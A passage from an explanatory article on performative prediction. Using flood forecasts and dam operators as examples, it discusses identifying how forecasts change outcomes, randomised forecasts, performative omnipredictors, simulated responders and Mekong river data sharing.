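| The forecast has no effect | $0.5x$ | 60 |
| The operator holds back half the forecast | $x - 0.5F$ | 80 |
| Only the forecast matters | $0.5F$ | 40 |

The second explanation is true, but more records of the same kind would never show this. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that the effect can't be identified in general if the model always gives the same forecast for the same inputs, as most forecasting models do. Each $x$ then comes with only one $F$, so we can't compare outcomes under different forecasts for the same $x$.

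They identified three situations in which the effect can be recovered. The simplest is **random variation in the forecasts**. Suppose the forecaster randomly adds 10 to the figure or subtracts 10 from it. For storms with an $x$ of 120, the peak is 65 after a forecast of 110 and 55 after a forecast of 130. Each extra unit of forecast therefore lowers the peak by half a unit, which rules out the other two explanations. Some organisations already add noise to their predictions to protect people's privacy, and that noise would also allow the effect to be recovered.

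**A forecast more complicated than the direct effect of the inputs** can also reveal how people respond to it. If the river rises linearly with rainfall but the forecast follows a curve, any curve in the outcomes must come from people's response to the forecast. This requires the analyst to know that the direct effect is simple, which would be a risky assumption for floods because a soaked basin sends much more of its rain to the river than a dry one.

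In the third situation, **forecasts have separate categories**, such as "warning" and "no warning". An analyst can then compare storms just above and just below the cut-off, as the Wisconsin dropout study did with students. This gives the warning's effect near the cut-off. Applying the result to much larger storms requires assuming that a warning has the same effect in those storms too.

Input errors can help too, if the analyst knows how large they tend to be. A faulty rain gauge, for example, accidentally changes the forecast without changing the river.

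Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the three main situations on US census records, with 200,000 training examples and a simulated response to the forecasts. When the old forecasts were a fixed linear function of the inputs, the second model attributed everything to the forecast, as in the last row of the table, and did worse on a new forecaster's data than a model that ignored the forecasts. When the old forecasts included noise, followed a more complicated formula or took only discrete values, the second model did about as well as one trained on the new forecaster's own data. The researchers chose the form of the simulated response to suit their conditions, so the experiment doesn't show how often real records meet those conditions.

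They advise changing a forecasting model gradually, because estimates become less reliable as the new forecasts move away from the old ones. Another limitation is that the method assumes one person's forecast doesn't affect anyone else. If a trial sends a low-flow forecast to 3 of a river's 60 growers and each responds by pumping 1 cubic foot per second (cfs), the flow falls by 3 cfs. Sending it to all 60 could lower the flow by 60 cfs, and by more if growers pump extra when they see their neighbours pumping.

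### Varying or withholding forecasts on purpose

Random variation is the most dependable source of evidence, so a forecaster could create it deliberately, most directly by withholding some warnings at random. In the false-alarm example, the share of withheld warnings followed by floods would estimate the true 80%.

No flood office should withhold warnings to estimate the share of storms that would flood the town without one, because each withheld warning adds 0.6 floods on average. Withholding 4 of the 20 warnings would cause 2 or 3 extra floods, and if 3 of those 4 storms flooded the town, the 95% confidence interval for the share would still run from 19% to 99%. Estimating the share to within 10 percentage points would take about 60 withheld warnings and cause about 37 extra floods.

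Small random changes to the forecast are less harmful but take longer to reveal how the operator responds. Suppose peaks vary by a standard deviation of 30 m³/s for reasons the forecaster can't predict. If the forecaster randomly shifts each forecast up or down by 10 m³/s, detecting the operator's response reliably would take about 280 storms. Shifts of 30 m³/s would reduce that to about 32 storms, but they would make half the peaks 15 m³/s higher and half 15 m³/s lower. This might be acceptable on a river where peaks stay well below flood level, but not in a town where an extra 15 m³/s would overtop a wall.

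Randomising is easier to defend where there isn't enough help for everyone. If a school has tutors for only 50 of 100 students with similar forecasts, it can choose by lottery without reducing the number of students it helps. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that random credit forecasts would mean random interest rates, which they say current regulation doesn't allow.

### One predictor for several aims

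Researchers can use randomised data for more than estimating the effect of one forecast. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) studies cases in which a forecast or decision affects the outcome but not the inputs. For example, a dropout warning can change whether a student graduates, but not the student's past test scores.

They consider outcomes that either happen or don't. Let $p(x, d)$ be the chance of the outcome for inputs $x$ after decision $d$, which can be an action or a published forecast. A loss $\ell$ expresses what the decision maker wants to avoid. The best decision is then

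$$d^*(x) = \arg\min_d E_{y \sim p(x,d)}[\ell(x, d, y)]$$

The same $p$ gives the best decision for any loss, so changing the loss doesn't require training a new model. A forecaster who wants accuracy can use the squared error, and a school that wants more graduates can use a loss of 1 for each student who doesn't graduate and 0 for each who does.

In practice nobody knows $p$, and it may be too complicated to learn. Kim and Perdomo proved that a much simpler predictor, which they call a performative omnipredictor, can be enough for choosing good decisions. Its designer lists the possible aims and a set of decision rules to compare it against. For every aim on the list, the decisions the predictor recommends have an average loss at most $\varepsilon$ above that of the best rule in the set. The predictor's size depends on how complicated the aims and rules are, not on how complicated the world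 is.

The learning method works by checking and correcting:

1. Collect cases in which the decision was chosen at random, with each option equally likely.
2. For each aim and rule, compare the loss the predictor expects with the loss in the data.
3. Make the same comparison for the decisions the predictor itself recommends.
4. If any comparison is off by more than the allowed error, adjust the predictor and check again.

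The number of corrections grows at most in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of aims and rules, so adding another aim requires little extra data.

Kim and Perdomo use an abstract example to show why ordinary training can fail here, and the same problem could plausibly arise on a river. Suppose an early release keeps the town dry in 80% of storms that are two days away, but in only 20% that have already begun, because the released water then adds to the flood. Without a release, the figures are reversed. If the two kinds of storm are equally common, releasing water makes no difference on average. A simple model that assumes a release has the same effect in every storm would always predict a 50% chance of the town staying dry, even with unlimited randomised data. The checking method would find the error if the set of rules included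 "release only when the storm is two days away".

Unlike the usual conditions for retraining, the guarantee doesn't require people to react weakly or gradually. It can also be extended to changes in the mix of cases, such as more severe storms, if the designer lists those changes during training. It no longer holds if people start responding differently to the same decision. On a river, the largest obstacle is the need for randomised decisions, because storms are few and a badly chosen release can be dangerous. Kim and Perdomo left open how to learn such a predictor from ordinary records.

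### Simulating people who respond

A forecaster can also test forecasts on simulated people. The program samples a storm and makes a forecast, a simulated operator reads it and chooses how much water to release, and the program uses physics to calculate the resulting flow. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that if the simulation is accurate enough, simple retraining works well, because the forecaster can run as many rounds as necessary without affecting real people.

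The physics is usually easier to simulate than the operator. To simulate the operator, the forecaster needs the release rule, past responses to forecasts, or interviews with the people involved. If these leave doubt about how the operator will act, it makes sense to test each forecast on several kinds of operator. The table shows the peak flow for a storm that would reach 120 m³/s without action.

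| Share of the forecast the operator holds back | Peak after a forecast of 80 | Peak after a forecast of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 100 | 90 |
| A half | 80 | 60 |
| Three-quarters | 60 | 30 |

A forecast of 80 is wrong by at most 20 here, and no other forecast has a smaller maximum error. A forecast of 120 could be wrong by up to 90. The forecaster can therefore choose sensibly without knowing which operator is real, but only if the real one resembles one of the simulated operators. An operator who opens the gates at a threshold, or who waits to see what the next dam does, would make all six figures wrong. Retraining for many rounds in the simulation could make this worse by fitting the forecasts to responses that the programmer invented.

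### Sharing data and release plans on the Mekong

Operators could remove much of the guesswork by telling forecasters what they plan to release. In the earlier example, where an operator releases either 60 or 140 m³/s, publishing a plan and following it nine times out of ten would raise the highest possible NSE from 0.36 to 0.77.

The Mekong has one of the longer records of data sharing between countries. The river rises in China, where it is called the Lancang, and China has dams upstream of Myanmar, Laos, Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam. The exchange has grown in stages:

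- From 2002 China supplied flood-season data from two stations, one on the main river and one on a tributary. PreventionWeb's *China to provide the Mekong River Commission with year-round water data* describes these as water levels and rainfall from June to October.
- In 2013 it added dry-season data during drought emergencies, according to SUMERNET's *How two decades of data sharing enables water collaboration*.
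- In October 2020 it agreed to send data from the two stations all year to the Mekong River Commission, which represents four of the downstream countries.
- On November 19, 2026, all six countries signed a memorandum on sharing hydrological information (Tuổi Trẻ's *Ký kết chia sẻ dữ liệu thủy văn sông Mekong* (2026)). It came at a ministerial meeting in Hanoi that Vietnam and China chaired together, according to Báo Đại Đoàn Kết's *Hợp tác Mekong* (2026). The countries agreed to share real-time information from 24 key stations, as Chu (2026), in *Sáu quốc gia tăng cường hợp tác quản lý nguồn nước Mekong*, reports.

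A station below a dam detects a release only after the water has left, whereas a release plan gives notice before the gates open. When the 2020 agreement was signed, the commission's chief executive, An Pich Hatda, asked for better notice of releases. An interviewee later told Sixth Tone that information on reservoir operation had "not been shared yet", and that countries had regarded running a dam as a sovereign matter. Two days before the 2026 memorandum, Vietnam was still asking China for more real-time information on how it operates its reservoirs (Báo Đầu Tư's *Việt Nam* (2026)).

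There is little evidence that sharing data has improved forecasts. VietnamPlus' *China, Mekong River Commission sign hydrological data provision agreement* describes better flood and drought forecasting as a purpose of the 2020 agreement but reports no measured improvement. Chu likewise describes better disaster forecasting as an expectation.

Forecasters could measure the gain by rerunning past forecasts with and without the Chinese data. They could also compare seasons. China was already sending data for the wet season (June to October), and the 2020 agreement added regular data for the dry season (November to May). If the data help, dry-season forecasts should have improved more than wet-season ones after 2020. New dams or unusual weather could also cause such a difference, so rerunning the forecasts would be the better test.

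A release plan can also go out of date if a downstream forecast based on it shows a flood and the operator changes the plan in response. The operator would help more by sharing the rule behind the plan, such as how much it will release at each level of expected inflow.

### Accurate forecasts and good outcomes

A flood office exists to protect people from floods, so one could object that scoring its forecasts for accuracy misses the point. Fybish and Susnjak describe two opposing views from the philosopher Donal Khosrowi's work. The "appraisal" view holds that a forecast's influence can be good, while the "mitigation" view holds that forecasters should model people's response and correct for it. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first could let forecasters' values shape their models until nobody trusts them, and the second could give up real benefits.

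In the false-alarm example, there is no conflict once the forecasts are scored correctly. Suppose each early release wastes water worth $1 million and each flood costs $5 million. With the 20 warnings, total costs are $40 million, compared with $80 million if the office issues none. A better forecaster who warned only of the 16 dangerous storms would reduce the total to $36 million. Greater accuracy about what would happen without action therefore leads to a better outcome, and only the apparent false-alarm share suggests otherwise.

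When a forecaster publishes a single number and people respond to it, accuracy can conflict with preventing harm. Suppose the operator holds back half the forecast flow and the town floods above 70 m³/s. The only forecast that comes true is 80 m³/s, and the town floods at that flow. A forecast of 100 m³/s keeps the town dry by lowering the peak to 70 m³/s, but it is 30 m³/s too high.

Exaggerating may not work for long, because the operator can learn to discount the forecasts. If the operator responds to a forecast of 100 by holding back only 25, the peak will be 95, which is worse than the 80 that an honest forecast gave. With conditional forecasts, the forecaster doesn't have to choose between honesty and a lower peak. The forecaster can publish a peak of 120 if the operator does nothing and 70 if the operator holds back 50, and an operator who wants to keep the town dry will hold back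 50.

This solution requires a single decision maker, and there is none when thousands of depositors read a forecast of a bank run or dozens of growers read a forecast of low flow. If several forecasts would each come true if published, as with the growers whose river could carry either 40 or 100 cfs, the forecaster can publish the one with the better outcome without losing accuracy. If only one would come true and it leads to a bad outcome, the forecaster has to give up either accuracy or the better outcome. Kim and Perdomo's predictor could estimate what each possible forecast would lead to, but somebody would still have to choose the loss function.
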